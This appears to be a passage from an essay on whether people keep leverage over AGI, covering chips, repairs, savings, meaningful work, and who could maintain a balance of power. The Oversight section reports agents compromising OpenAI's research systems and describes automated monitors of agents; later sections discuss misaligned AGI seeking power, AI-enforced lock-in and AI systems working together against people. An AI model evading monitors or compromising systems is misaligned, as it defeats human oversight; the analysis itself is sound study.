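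Power stations and data centres need builders and electricians too. Employers wouldn't pay the higher wages that Lichtenberg reported in data-centre construction if robots could do the work as cheaply. Equipment is a bottleneck as well, since three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines.

Equipment in a running data centre breaks often. Meta reported that when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected interruptions stopped the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Hardware problems caused roughly three-quarters of them. Software handled nearly all the restarts, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. However, broken machines still need repair after software moves their work to spare ones.

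Technicians who refused to replace failed chips would have much less leverage over a data centre's owner than those who refused to repair its cooling system. If 1% of the chips failed each month and nobody replaced them, 89% would still work after a year. A failed cooling system could stop the whole building within minutes.

These examples predate the latest research figures, and robots have been improving. Physical work could still take far longer to automate than mental work, as in Bara's example.

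### Oversight

People also monitor what AI does, although software already does most of the monitoring. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automated monitor checked every action before an agent carried it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work as suspicious each week, about 50 of which went to people.

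People want human oversight of AI because they don't fully trust it, not because AI needs oversight to function. Oversight gives people power only if they can stop what they object to. In July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used to train models after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems. On 7 August, it further restricted a model called Astra because of evidence that it might be capable of serious cyberattacks.

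The computing capacity used to train Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, but researchers offset about 85% of that drop by using more capacity for other models. By OpenAI's own account, then, managers could still restrain a particular model. But to slow AI research as a whole, they would have to limit the total computing capacity available to researchers.

### Customers and savers

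Much of the money that AI companies need ultimately comes from people. Some buy goods and services that AI helps produce, and some invest their savings in AI companies. Of 58 Anthropic customers, most said that AI was valuable because it helped them do more or provide a better service, rather than because it cut costs. Companies that use AI to produce more need somebody to buy the extra output.

But those buyers don't have to be workers. If income moved from workers to the owners of machines, the owners could buy more for themselves or invest in more machines. In the meantime, sales could fall in industries that depend on workers' spending, as in the layoff trap described by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas.

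In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask when automation could also continue without workers' savings. In their model, some machine income comes from ordinary capital, such as buildings and equipment. The rest comes from "artificial labour", meaning AI and robots that do people's work but can be owned and multiplied like any other machine. The owners save part of the income from each.

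Continued automation requires investment to replace worn-out equipment, improve AI and automate more tasks. Edhan and Hellman define breakaway as the point where saving from machine income is enough to pay for all of this. If everyone with machine income saves the same fraction of it, the condition is:

saving rate × machine income ≥ required investment

An economy might produce 100 a year and need to invest 20, while machine owners save 30% of their income from machines. If machine income is 40, the owners save 12, and the other 8 has to come from workers' savings. If it is 70, the owners save 21, which covers the investment with 1 left over. Breakaway occurs when machine income reaches about 67, because the owners' savings then cover the full 20.

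At that point, people could still be earning a third of all income and doing work that machines can't do. Edhan and Hellman stress that automation can pay for itself while production still needs people. Workers would then have lost any influence their savings gave them, but they could still strike. Or machines could do almost everything while automation still depended on workers' savings, because the last tasks were so expensive to automate.

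Breakaway might not last, for the same reason. In the simplest version of the model, halving the share of tasks that people do doubles the cost of automating at the same rate. If 5 of the 20 invested went towards automating new tasks when people did a fifth of all tasks, that 5 would become 10 when people did a tenth. Total investment would rise to 25, and machine income would have to reach about 83 to cover it. Edhan and Hellman allow for slower progress near the end, which would keep the cost down.

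Automation can increase the savings available to fund more automation while making the economy less productive. Suppose 30 percent of machine income is saved. If automating another group of tasks reduced output from 100 to 98 but raised machine income from 70 to 75, those savings would rise from 21 to 22.5. Investors who expected wages to fall might also start to rely less on workers' savings while that money was still useful, because they would need time to change how they raised money.

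The model classifies savings by the type of income they come from, so a nurse's reinvested share dividends count as machine saving. Ordinary people could therefore still be paying for automation after breakaway, as owners. Workers also wouldn't lose much bargaining power at breakaway, because millions of savers seldom act together, and many don't know what their pension funds invest in.

### Which kinds of dependence might last longest

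Edhan and Hellman also show why people might keep most jobs until quite late. In their model, a person stays in a job until machines can do all its core tasks. If the tasks machines can do are spread randomly across jobs, the share of jobs people keep depends on how many core tasks each job has.

| Share of tasks automated | Jobs people keep, with one core task | Jobs people keep, with ten core tasks |
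|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 65% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% |

In the last column, people lose about a third of the jobs as automation goes from nothing to 90%, then more than half as it goes from 90% to 99%. Real tasks aren't spread so evenly, and a job made up entirely of office work could disappear while plumbers kept their jobs. But the example is a reason not to treat steady employment as proof that people will remain necessary.

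Different people control each of the things AI needs, and some kinds of dependence would be easier to end than others.

| What AI needs | Who could withhold it | What could end the need |
|---|---|---|
| Research judgement | Senior researchers at AI companies | AI that can choose good questions and abandon bad ideas |
| Software review | Engineers | AI reviewers that companies trust |
| Advanced chips | A few companies, their staff and their governments | Automated factories |
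| Power and construction | Equipment makers, power companies and builders | Robots that can work on building sites |
| Repairs | Technicians | Robots, or equipment that seldom breaks |
| Oversight | Managers and regulators | A decision to do without it |
| Spending and savings | Millions of people, mostly acting separately | Owners of machines who spend and invest enough themselves |

Chip making, construction and difficult repairs will probably need people the longest. To do this work without people, AI would have to control large numbers of reliable robots, and people would have to build the first of those robots and the factories to make more. AI may stop needing people's research judgement sooner, since AI companies are working directly on automating it and can test each new model within days. Human oversight is the hardest to predict, because it could end at any time or continue long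 after AI had stopped needing people for anything else.

The most durable dependence would therefore give leverage to relatively few people. By Mohseni's reasoning, a group has leverage only if AI can't get what the group supplies from anyone else. ASML has been in that position, but a shopper, a programmer or a nurse is not. ASML's employees would have to act together to use this leverage, and they might seek higher pay for themselves rather than better terms for everyone.

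Governments have already used control over chip-making machines as leverage. The Netherlands, under pressure from the United States, has stopped ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China. This has made it harder for Chinese companies to produce advanced chips, but also given China a strong reason to develop its own machines. If China succeeds, the Dutch government and ASML will both lose leverage, even though chip making may still need thousands of people.

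## Can people live well without being needed?

An arrangement could give people secure incomes and votes that count, and still leave most of them with nothing to do that anyone depends on. If this made their lives worse than before AI, the arrangement would fail the baseline test however much money they had, and they might stop supporting it. Keynes feared something like this in 1930, when his only evidence was the idle rich. Researchers have since studied many other people who live without work, but never a whole society of them.

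### What a job provides

A bus driver gets more than pay from her job. It gets her out of bed at five and gives her week structure. When a stranger asks what she does, she has an answer that people respect. She spent months learning to steer a long bus round the tight corners of the old town, and she is proud of that skill. She also knows that forty people would be late without a driver.

A job can give a person income, daily structure, status, achievement and a sense of being needed. Most adults depend on a job for income, but they can find the rest elsewhere. Amateur climbers achieve things, and the unpaid chair of a village council has status. Many jobs, such as packing boxes on irregular night shifts, provide little besides income.

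Most jobs make people needed only for the work they do, and AI threatens that kind of need first. A bus driver's passengers need a driver, but not her in particular. If she falls ill, the depot sends someone else and few of them notice. Her father, who waits all week for her Sunday visit, wouldn't accept a replacement.

The social psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that unemployed people suffer mainly because they lose the benefits of work other than pay, such as time structure, status and shared purpose. David Fryer replied that they suffer mainly because they lose money, and with it the ability to plan their lives. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales et al., 2026), a review by Google DeepMind researchers, describes an Australian study that tested both theories on unemployed people. Financial strain was the best predictor of how they felt, but status, time structure and shared purpose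 mattered too. Social contact made no clear difference.

### Evidence from people without jobs

In the winter of 1931–32, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian town whose factory had closed. They visited families, asked people to write down how they spent their days, and timed them walking down the main street. People had more free time than before and did less with it. Borrowing from the town library fell by about half in two years, although the library had stopped charging. Men walked slowly and kept stopping. The women, whom the researchers called unpaid rather than unemployed, walked faster because they still had homes to run.

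But the people of Marienthal were also very poor, and many families were short of food, so the study can't separate the effects of idleness from those of poverty.

From 2020 to 2024, the Austrian employment service offered a job to every Marienthal resident who had been out of work for about nine months or more. Kasy and Lehner evaluated the scheme in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025). They paired the 62 initial participants and randomly chose which of each pair would start four months before the other. Those already at work had more structure in their days, a stronger sense of shared purpose and more recognition than those still waiting, and the gains largely lasted in later years.

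The new jobs also raised people's incomes, so this trial has the same problem as the original study. But people still waiting to start already felt better about their lives and their status than similar unemployed people in other towns. Some of the benefit therefore came from knowing they had a place, before they had done any of the work.

Other research on unemployment has used factory closures, in which everyone loses their job whether or not they were good at it. Chan and colleagues review one such study from Denmark, which has a generous welfare state. Workers' risk of dying was 79% higher in the year they lost their jobs, and still 11% higher twenty years later. Unemployed people rate their lives as a whole much lower than employed people do, but some studies find that their average mood over a day is about the same, because they spend more of the day on leisure.

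Much of the harm of unemployment seems to come from shame. When unemployed Germans officially retired, their life satisfaction rose significantly, though their incomes and routines hardly changed. A British study found that unemployment hurt people less if their partners or many others in their region were also out of work. People would have no reason to be ashamed of lacking a job if nobody had one. But shame isn't the whole explanation, because job loss increased deaths more where local unemployment was high.

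Lottery winners show what people do when they no longer need a wage. In American and Swedish studies, between 85% and 89% of them kept working, although many took unpaid leave or cut their hours. The average prize in the Swedish study was just under $400,000, which few people could live on for the rest of their lives. In one American study the average was $7.2 million, but those who kept working had won an average of $5.2 million, so the minority who stopped must have averaged around $20 million. People seem to value work a great deal, but fewer keep working as the prize gets bigger. The winners who kept working also had jobs that someone still needed them to do, and they could leave whenever they liked.

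The evidence from retirement is more encouraging. Over 90% of American retirees say they are satisfied with their lives. One study that followed people through the change found that about 70% felt much the same as before, 25% felt worse for a while and then recovered, and 5% felt steadily better. It found no group that stayed worse off, though it left out anyone who died within about eight years. But retirement seems to speed up the decline of memory and other mental abilities. The 20% to 30% of retirees who felt forced to stop working, for example by an employer or poor health, also fared worse than those who chose to stop.

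Pensioners have usually had a career, and other people think they have earned their rest, but neither would be true of a twenty-year-old who never had a chance to work. AGI would also leave people without work whether they liked it or not, so people who were forced to retire may be a better guide to its effects than those who chose to.

To test a guaranteed income, the research organisation OpenResearch gave $1,000 a month to 1,000 low-income Americans aged 21 to 40, chosen at random, for three years from 2020. It gave a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Those who received the larger payment worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and spent more time on leisure. They felt less stressed in the first year, but the difference had disappeared by the second. The payments were too small and ended too soon to replace a career, and most people kept working, so the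 trial did not test life without work.

Chan and colleagues left basic-income trials out of their review because most participants still work, yet they conclude that basic income would fall well short of what people need. This is a reasonable inference from the groups they did review, but those groups lived in societies where most adults worked, and most of their members had families and friends who needed them. The evidence suggests that people can live well without a job if they have money, choose to stop working and don't lose respect. We can infer much less from it about people whom nobody needs for anything.

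### Danaher's case for games

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher argues that people should want to be rid of work. He thinks work is bad for most people and getting worse, because it is insecure and unequally paid, and it gives employers too much control over their workers' lives. One person can't fix this by finding a better job, since the faults are built into how economies organise work.

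Danaher doesn't think leisure would automatically be good. If AI makes the discoveries and solves the social problems, people's efforts no longer change much in the world, and people lose a major source of achievement. One remedy would be to merge with technology to keep up, but Danaher prefers that people withdraw into games and other pursuits whose outcomes matter little outside them. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game as choosing to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could walk over and drop the ball in the hole, but then she wouldn't be playing golf. A machine that plays better doesn't spoil her game, because the point is for her to get the ball in the hole under golf's rules.

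Chess has remained popular even though computers now play it better than people. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a phone can now beat any human player. Chess.com still passed 100 million registered members in 2022, and people watch grandmasters whose mistakes a free program can point out instantly. Players also use these programs to learn. Playing well is still an achievement because players have always measured themselves against other people and their own past play.

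Not everyone wants to keep playing a game once machines play it better. Lee Sedol, one of the best ever players of the board game Go, retired in 2019, three years after losing to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo. He said that even if he became the best human player, there would be something he couldn't beat. Online chess also needs constant policing, since any player can secretly get moves from a computer. Invented challenges such as games last only if people agree to keep machines out and someone catches the cheats.

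Most chess players also have jobs, school or families, so the popularity of chess doesn't show that games could fill a whole life. Games can make people needed as well as skilled, but usually only when they belong to a group. If a member of a club's four-person team quits, the others have to play a match one short, while strangers who played him online can find other opponents.

### Bostrom's surviving purposes

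In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes a world where machines do all the jobs from one where they also do everything else better than people can. In the second world, a robot might comfort a child better than a parent could, and a runner could get fit by taking a pill. Many hobbies would also lose their point, because people do them partly for results that a machine could deliver more easily.

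Bostrom thinks people would still have a good deal to live for if they weren't needed. Pleasure doesn't need a purpose, and neither does contemplating something beautiful. People could still do things for their own sake, or set themselves goals that rule out help from machines, as chess players do. He also thinks some purposes would survive because of people's ties to one another and to their traditions. A boy may want his grandfather to watch him play football, and a robot spectator can't satisfy that wish. A widow who promised to tend her husband's grave wouldn't keep her promise by sending a machine.

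In such cases, someone wants the person as well as what the person does, so a machine doesn't become a substitute by being more capable. This is the strongest answer to the fear that nobody would be needed, but it holds only if people keep wanting each other in this way. A boy who had grown up with an always patient AI companion might not care whether his grandfather came. Even if he did, the visits would still leave many hours of his grandfather's day empty.

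### The reply that contribution matters

Other writers think people need to be useful and that games are no substitute for this. Commonplace's *Work Will Always Matter* draws on Plato, who held that some things, such as knowledge, are good both in themselves and for their results. The essay argues that work is one of them. A carpenter learns what wood can bear and how to join it, and the result meets somebody's need. The essay also cites Catholic teaching that people become more fully human through work, and the sociologist Musa al-Gharbi, who believes a society where machines had removed the need to work "would be hell".

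Al-Gharbi's evidence is that people who can't work are often miserable even when their material needs are met. Retirees are evidence against such a broad claim. Unlike many retirees, disabled people and laid-off workers didn't choose to stop working, and many are in pain or feel ashamed.

The carpenter is a harder case for Danaher. After AGI, the carpenter could still master woodworking and build a table for pleasure. But if a machine could make a better table for almost nothing, his work would no longer meet a need, unless someone wanted a table made by him. Danaher can accept this, since he thinks mastery is enough. Someone who thinks a good life includes making a real difference to others would say the carpenter has lost something that a hobby can't replace.

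Wenger (2026), in *Philosophy Mondays*, thinks people look to jobs for meaning mainly because industrial society taught them to. He expects them to find meaning elsewhere, as they did when hunter-gatherers became farmers and farmers moved to factories. He suggests religion and relationships, but admits that religions have caused brutal conflicts and that families and other groups can harm their members. Wenger may be right that a salaried career is a recent source of identity. But hunter-gatherers and farmers were still needed by the people they fed, so neither change shows that people can live well without being needed.

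### Roles kept for people

If contribution matters, a society could deliberately keep some roles for people. In *The Politics of Manufactured Purpose*, Frey expects politicians to offer compulsory service, jobs legally reserved for people, and limits on automation. He notes that people already invent roles for one another, and that nobody calls coaching children's baseball a fake job. He also thinks people can tell whether they are needed or just being kept busy.

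One way to tell whether a person's role is real is to ask who would be worse off if the person stayed at home, and whether they would rather have had a machine. A football team needs its goalkeeper only because the rules stop the other players from using their hands, but her role is still real because everyone on the pitch wants to play by those rules. A patient, by contrast, wants to get well and may not care who cures him. If the law bans AI from treating him so that doctors can keep their purpose, he needs a doctor only because of the ban.

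A ban on AI reading medical scans without a doctor could preserve doctors' sense of purpose but harm patients. Suppose AI alone misses two tumours in every hundred, and AI with a doctor who sometimes overrules it misses three. The ban would then lead to one more missed tumour in every hundred. Many people might accept that risk. In a Quinnipiac University poll (2026), 81% of Americans said they would want both AI and a human to read a medical scan, and only 3% would rely on AI alone. Most wanted a human involved even if AI were proven more accurate. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, attributes this to distrust of AI, which could fade as people get used to it.

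Another drawback of reserved occupations is that they give purpose to the people who hold them but keep everyone else out. Frey compares them to medieval guilds, such as the linen-twisters of Cologne, who banned horse-powered wheels to protect their own jobs. The case for reserving a job is stronger when people would want a human even if AI were more accurate. For example, a defendant may want a jury of people who could one day stand in his place. Market demand for human service would preserve some of these jobs without a law.

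National service could reach far more people. Bennett (2026), who runs an organisation that promotes it, describes young people tutoring children, responding to disasters, building affordable housing and staffing health clinics. During the Great Depression, the US government's Civilian Conservation Corps employed young men to plant trees and build parks. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that taking part lengthened the men's lives by about a year and raised their lifetime earnings by 4.6%. But the country needed that work, and the men went on to jobs that also needed doing. A year of service may lead to a career now, but after AGI it might lead only to more service.

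The public jobs that Gulf governments give their citizens resemble permanent roles kept for the holder's sake. They have offered good pay, security and light duties, and public employees in Arab countries report being happier than private-sector employees. This suggests that people can be content in work their country could do without, but the good pay and security may explain much of their happiness.

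The guaranteed jobs in Marienthal came closer to meeting real needs. Kasy and Lehner's slides on the scheme (2022) list childcare, gardening, renovation, carpentry and projects that participants thought up themselves. INET Oxford forecast that a place would cost €29,841 a year, about as much as unemployment benefits. But spending rose by 28% at first, then fell as more people found ordinary jobs, an option they wouldn't have after AGI.

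Care may be the largest source of roles in which people are needed as particular individuals. A lonely old man can want a certain neighbour's company even if a machine cooks and cleans for him. But being needed can also become a burden. Chan and colleagues report that grandparents who babysit occasionally tend to have better mental health, while those who become a child's main carer are often under strain. Machines could help by taking over the lifting and the night shifts, leaving people to provide company, which is hard to replace.

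These roles wouldn't have to be full-time. Among older people, researchers find benefits from as little as an hour or two of volunteering a week, especially when others show appreciation. In a town with 10,000 adults, two hours each would be 20,000 hours a week, or 500 full-time jobs. So if only a twentieth of the work a town does today still needed people, every adult could do some of it. It is unknown whether two hours would help a healthy thirty-year-old as much as a pensioner.

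Civic office has an advantage over the other roles because it is partly up to people to decide how they live together. Towns could choose jurors and members of citizens' councils by lot, so that everyone had a turn. But a council member is needed only if the council's decisions count. If officials treated those decisions as advice and followed the AI anyway, serving on the council would also be just a way to keep busy.

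### Service or cash

People may reject an income that comes with no role, even if it would be good for them. More in Common's *An Unexpected Solution to AI Economic Uncertainty* reports that seven times as many Americans preferred financial support and job training earned through service as preferred direct payments like a basic income. Advocates of national service often cite this as a 7 to 1 preference for paid service over cash. More in Common, a research group, ran the survey with American Service Project, an organisation that promotes national service. The heads of the two organisations write in the Washington Examiner's *AI is eliminating the bottom rung. National service can replace it* (2026) that the survey sampled over 3,000 people and that only one in ten backed anything like a basic income.

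The survey is real, but the ratio exaggerates how much people dislike cash. The service option also offered training, and the survey defined service as voluntary, mostly civilian work for young adults. People opposed service when the researchers described it as compulsory. Neither account gives the full wording of the question.

Other surveys find a weaker form of the same preference. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) asked Americans what the government should do first about jobs lost to AI. Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* asked people in 64 countries, most of them under 35, to choose between a society with guaranteed jobs and one with guaranteed income. Lehner's *What Do Unemployed Workers Want* (2026) asked unemployed Austrians about each policy separately, so they could support both.

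| Survey | People surveyed | Support for work | Support for cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| More in Common | Over 3,000 Americans | Seven times the support for cash | About 10% |
| Blue Rose Research | 6,594 Americans | 54% | 17% |
| Collective Intelligence Project | 1,041 people in 64 countries | 52% | 39% |
| Lehner | 1,215 unemployed Austrians | 84% | 62% |

Most of the Austrians supported both policies, and hardly anyone wanted the income but not the jobs. Lehner's question favoured jobs, because the basic income would have replaced existing benefits while the guaranteed job would have added to them. Support for guaranteed jobs rose from 73% to 88% when the offer went up from €1,000 to €1,500 a month, so people weren't thinking only of purpose.

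Few people now find a world without work attractive, even though many don't consider their current job a good one. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports that Blue Rose asked 12,000 Americans to imagine machines doing almost all paid work. Even among the younger respondents, fewer than 30% welcomed the freedom to pursue their interests. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 67% said their job made a meaningful contribution, but only 27% said it met their own definition of a good job. People's views of a world without work might change once it became normal.

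### Whether lost purpose would unsettle the balance

People who felt useless might attack an arrangement that kept them comfortable, or they might not bother to defend it. Marienthal is evidence for apathy, because people there dropped out of clubs and political life instead of revolting. Subscriptions to the main socialist newspaper fell by about 60%, even though it offered the unemployed a cheaper rate. A population like that would be easy to govern, but it might not notice or resist if the government began to cut people's payments.

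People who have just lost a position they expected to keep seem more likely to be angry. The Commonplace essay treats a revolt by office workers whose qualifications no longer secure a middle-class life as a serious possibility. Frey imagines a movement with the slogan "We still matter". It could build care networks and local councils, or it could give its supporters made-up jobs and blame a convenient enemy. People would have good reason to join even if their incomes were safe.

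The danger is probably greatest when some people have lost their jobs and others haven't. Those without work feel like failures compared with those who still have it, and those still working may resent paying for people who do nothing. The Washington Examiner's *Americans Still Believe in Work. The AI Crowd Hasn't Gotten the Memo* (2026) reports strong public support for making able-bodied adults work or look for work in return for benefits. If voters kept that rule after the jobs had gone, people would have to keep applying for work that didn't exist. The resentment and shame might fade once hardly anyone worked, and children who had never expected a career might not miss one.

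Roles with real responsibility could make the arrangement more stable in the meantime. People who run a rescue team or a school board know one another, meet regularly and are used to making decisions together. If a government stopped their payments, they would be much better prepared to organise against it than people who had spent ten years at home alone.

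## Who could maintain the balance?

Someone would have to defend secure incomes, votes that count and roles worth having against those who would gain by ending them. Any maintainer, such as the courts or a treaty organisation, has interests of its own, so something has to make it do its job. People who propose an arrangement usually name a maintainer without saying what would do this.

### The regress of enforcement

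A country could pay everyone a dividend from a public fund that owns part of every AI company. The fund's managers could steal from it, so an auditor would check their accounts. The managers could bribe the auditor, so a court would need the power to send the auditor to prison. The government could ignore the court, so someone would have to restrain the government, and any enforcer added to do that would need to be restrained too.

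Democracies deal with this by arranging checks on power in a circle, so that nobody is at the top. Voters can remove the government, the government pays the police, the police carry out the courts' orders, and the courts protect the right to vote. This works only while each group has leverage over the others. Voters' leverage has come partly from taxes, strikes and military service, and AGI would weaken all three sources.

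A chain of enforcers can also end with one that wants to keep the rules, like a judge who turns down a bribe that nobody would discover. Hinton's AI with maternal instincts would be this kind of enforcer. But someone watching a judge refuse a bribe can't tell whether the judge is honest or waiting for a bigger one.

Some people trust mutual checks and want many powers that can restrain one another. Others think a contest among those powers would end badly, so they want a single guardian strong enough to stop it.

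### Many powers that check each other

In 1788, James Madison defended the US Constitution's division of power by writing that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that powerful agents with conflicting goals often settle into a balance that isn't catastrophic. This has happened between species and between groups of people, and the post argues that there is no reason to expect anything different between people and AGI.

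However, a balance among strong powers can be terrible for weaker ones. In the eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria kept one another in check partly by dividing Poland among themselves, and Poland was not an independent state from 1795 to 1918. Similarly, a balance that avoids catastrophe for the main powers could leave people far worse off than they were before AI.

People might do better if the strongest powers were evenly matched. Suppose two rival groups of AI systems each control 49% of the world's military and economic strength, people control the other 2%, and any alliance with more than half can get its way. Either group can win by allying with people, so both have a reason to treat people well, just as two large parties seek a small party's support when neither has a majority in parliament. But if one group grows to 51%, or the two groups make a deal, they no longer have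 that reason.

Some also hope that competition will favour decent behaviour, because those who cooperate do better. A commenter on *When does competition lead to recognisable values* doubts that friendship, democracy and liberalism would win a contest between AGIs, since AI systems can merge or copy themselves. A person who wants to start a large business has to attract partners and treat them well enough that they stay, but an AI with enough computers could staff the business with copies of itself.

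### Whether goodness can compete

In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) grants that human workers won't be able to compete with AI in the long run. But he separates the work from the values that direct it. Parents who hire a security guard don't protect their children themselves, yet the guard's work serves their values. In the same way, AI could do all the work and still serve human values.

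Carlsmith asks whether good values would survive competition even if developers had solved the technical problem of aligning AI. He thinks people often confuse two dangers. The first is a race that every competitor would rather avoid, such as an arms race in which both sides would prefer to have fewer weapons and spend the money elsewhere. Coordination can in principle fix this, because an enforceable agreement would leave everyone better off.

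The harder danger is that good values may be a handicap. An optimist would answer with what the AI researcher Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption, that agents with good values can copy whatever their rivals do to gain resources and then use the resources for something better. For example, a group that wants to fill the universe with happy people could build the same ships and fight the same wars as a group that wants to fill it with paper clips. The two groups would differ only in what they do with the galaxies they win.

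Carlsmith's main counterexample is "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust that reached a new galaxy might burn all of it to reach the next one 1% faster. The group that wants happy people wouldn't copy this, because it wants the galaxy for people to live in. If both groups set out at nearly the speed of light for a galaxy 100 million light years away, a 1% speed advantage would get the locusts there about a million years earlier. If arriving first were enough to keep a galaxy, the locusts would get all of them.

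A group that wants paper clips would agree not to burn galaxies, since it needs the metal. But no one could strike that bargain with locusts, because they want to burn galaxies. Everyone else would have to agree never to create locusts, check that nobody did, and stop anyone who tried.

Carlsmith lists several less exotic handicaps for agents with good values. They may refuse to lie or steal, have frail human bodies to protect, and stop to reflect while their rivals act. They may also use resources to ensure that their successors share their values. The competitive success of liberal democracies so far does not reassure him, because a century of experience covers only a few of the possible ways to organise a society.

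How much this matters depends partly on physics. If ships soon reach a top speed that more fuel can't raise, and settled galaxies are easy to defend, locusts gain little by burning resources. Some people Carlsmith has talked to are confident that both conditions hold, but he isn't. A commenter on his talk estimated that leaving locusts alone would lose about 20% of the future's expected value, but thought serious countermeasures would be necessary if attack proved easier than defence.

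Carlsmith also considers whether a world of locusts would be as bleak as it sounds. Locusts would have to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and win wars, and intelligence may bring consciousness with it. Their world might be as varied as a rainforest. But it could have all this without any people in it, so it would still fail the test of being good for people.

### A single guardian

The usual answer to Carlsmith's problem is to limit competition, for example by banning the creation of locusts or restricting the growth of military power. A world government or a dominant AI system could enforce such limits, since no rival would be strong enough to break them. Either could also ban weapons that might destroy civilisation, which competing states might never manage to do.

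Carlsmith finds this kind of control frightening, though he thinks the best futures would require a good deal of it. He compares it to Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. People who call for more control tend to picture their favourite version of it, but they may get a tyranny, or an incompetent guardian that lets nobody try anything new. A guardian would also have to stop bad competition inside its own ranks without stopping people from learning and changing their minds.

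Until now, no guardian could have lasted very long. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by the research organisation Forethought, describes what brought down earlier regimes. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Soviet party members lost faith partly because they saw that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Leaders died and their successors changed course, new technologies such as the printing press spread new ideas, and soldiers joined rebellions.

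AGI could remove each of these causes. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and its citizens would have no happier country to compare it with. AI officials wouldn't age, and AI soldiers that shared the regime's goals wouldn't rebel. A new invention would be unlikely to give opponents of a dominant regime enough of an advantage to overthrow it. Ageing may matter less than the other causes. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis which found that ending ageing would add only about four years to the average dictator's rule.

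A regime would also need to keep its goals from changing by accident. The simplest protection is to store several copies of its instructions and follow the majority. If each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a year, and the regime repairs the damage every year, at least two of three copies will be corrupted in the same year about once in 3,400 years. With five copies, a majority will be corrupted about once in 100,000 years. This works only if the copies fail independently, and it doesn't protect against a mistake in the original instructions, which would be in every copy.

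Written instructions don't cover every new situation, which is one reason people still argue about how the Bible applies to modern inventions. A regime could instead preserve AI systems that had learned its founders' views in detail. For a hard decision, it could start a fresh copy whose views had not had a chance to drift, or let many systems with different experiences vote. *AGI and Lock-in* concludes that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years.

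The same methods would work for almost any goal. They could protect free elections or a ban on terrible weapons, but could equally protect one family's rule or force everyone to revere a particular religion. People who want human rights to last can't count on nobody developing these methods, since a tyrant would want them too.

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that such institutions are possible and leaves open how likely they are, but notes that even a small yearly chance adds up. If society had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of entering a state it could never leave, it would have a 63% chance of entering one within a thousand years. This could also happen in stages, without anyone planning it all at once. Leaders who only wanted to stay safe for a few decades could pay for the surveillance and central enforcement, and later leaders could cheaply make them permanent.

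As a middle course between many powers and a single guardian, groups that disagree could together design an AI system that represents a compromise and has enough power to enforce it. Each group would then have to trust the AI to uphold the deal, instead of trusting the other groups to keep it.

The LessWrong post *Well foundedness as an organizing principle of healthy minds* argues that a coalition held together by top-down control is much less robust than one whose members want to cooperate. If so, a guardian that ruled through unwilling soldiers and clerks would be less robust. This is less of a problem for a guardian whose soldiers and clerks are machines that share its goals. Such a guardian could be robust even if the people it ruled were miserable.

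### Ngo's healthy unequal relations

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who gave the other keynote at the first Post-AGI workshop, expects future beings to differ enormously in intelligence and power. He would aim for what *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* calls "healthy asymmetric" relations, such as those between parents and children, instead of trying to keep these beings equal. A small child is better off because a good parent is far more powerful.

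An audience member asked how to get such love and care started. According to Schaeffer's notes, Ngo replied that an earlier version of his vision had been an aristocracy in which only the wishes of the more capable mattered. He said that combining unequal power with modern ideas of equality was new and that much work remained.

Some philosophers would say that unequal power and equality can't fully combine. *Wealth, Power, and Equality* (2025) argues that unequal power itself makes a relationship unequal, as it does between a king and his subjects. On that view, a kind king improves his subjects' lives without making them his equals.

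Parents don't maintain a healthy relationship with their children alone. Grandparents, teachers and doctors may notice when something is wrong, and a court can take a child away from cruel parents. Children also grow up, while people might never catch up with AI. A court-appointed guardian for an adult with severe dementia may be a closer comparison. The guardian makes the decisions but has to account for the money, and the court can replace them. Ngo's proposal describes how a powerful AI should treat people, but it would still need the equivalent of that court.

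### Six candidates

A maintainer needs some leverage over those who would break the arrangement and some check on its own behaviour.

| Candidate | Its leverage | Who checks it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| National governments | Laws, police, taxes, and control over land and power supplies | Voters, courts and other states | A leader escapes the checks, or the state fears falling behind its rivals |
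| AI companies | Control over training and running their models | Governments, customers, staff and shareholders | Restraint costs them business, or they lose control of their models |
| International bodies | Inspections, and trade sanctions by members | Member states | A powerful country refuses to join or walks out |
| Citizens | Votes, protests, lawsuits, and strikes while work matters | Courts and one another | Nobody needs their cooperation, or they can't organise |
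| Markets | Lost profits and customers | Regulators and courts | Much of the harm falls on outsiders |
| AI systems | Speed, constant monitoring and control of machines | Developers and other AI systems | They share the same flaws or work together against people |

National governments are the only candidates that can already imprison a company director or cut the power to a data centre. The checks on their power are also the best tested, at least in democracies. They would be a poor choice if AI freed their leaders from those checks. Even a well-meaning government may hesitate to restrain its own companies while a rival country leaves its companies unrestrained.

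AI companies can act faster than anyone else, since their engineers can stop a training run within minutes and know more about their models than an inspector would. But each company has to decide how much business to give up to be careful, and it has a financial interest in giving up little.

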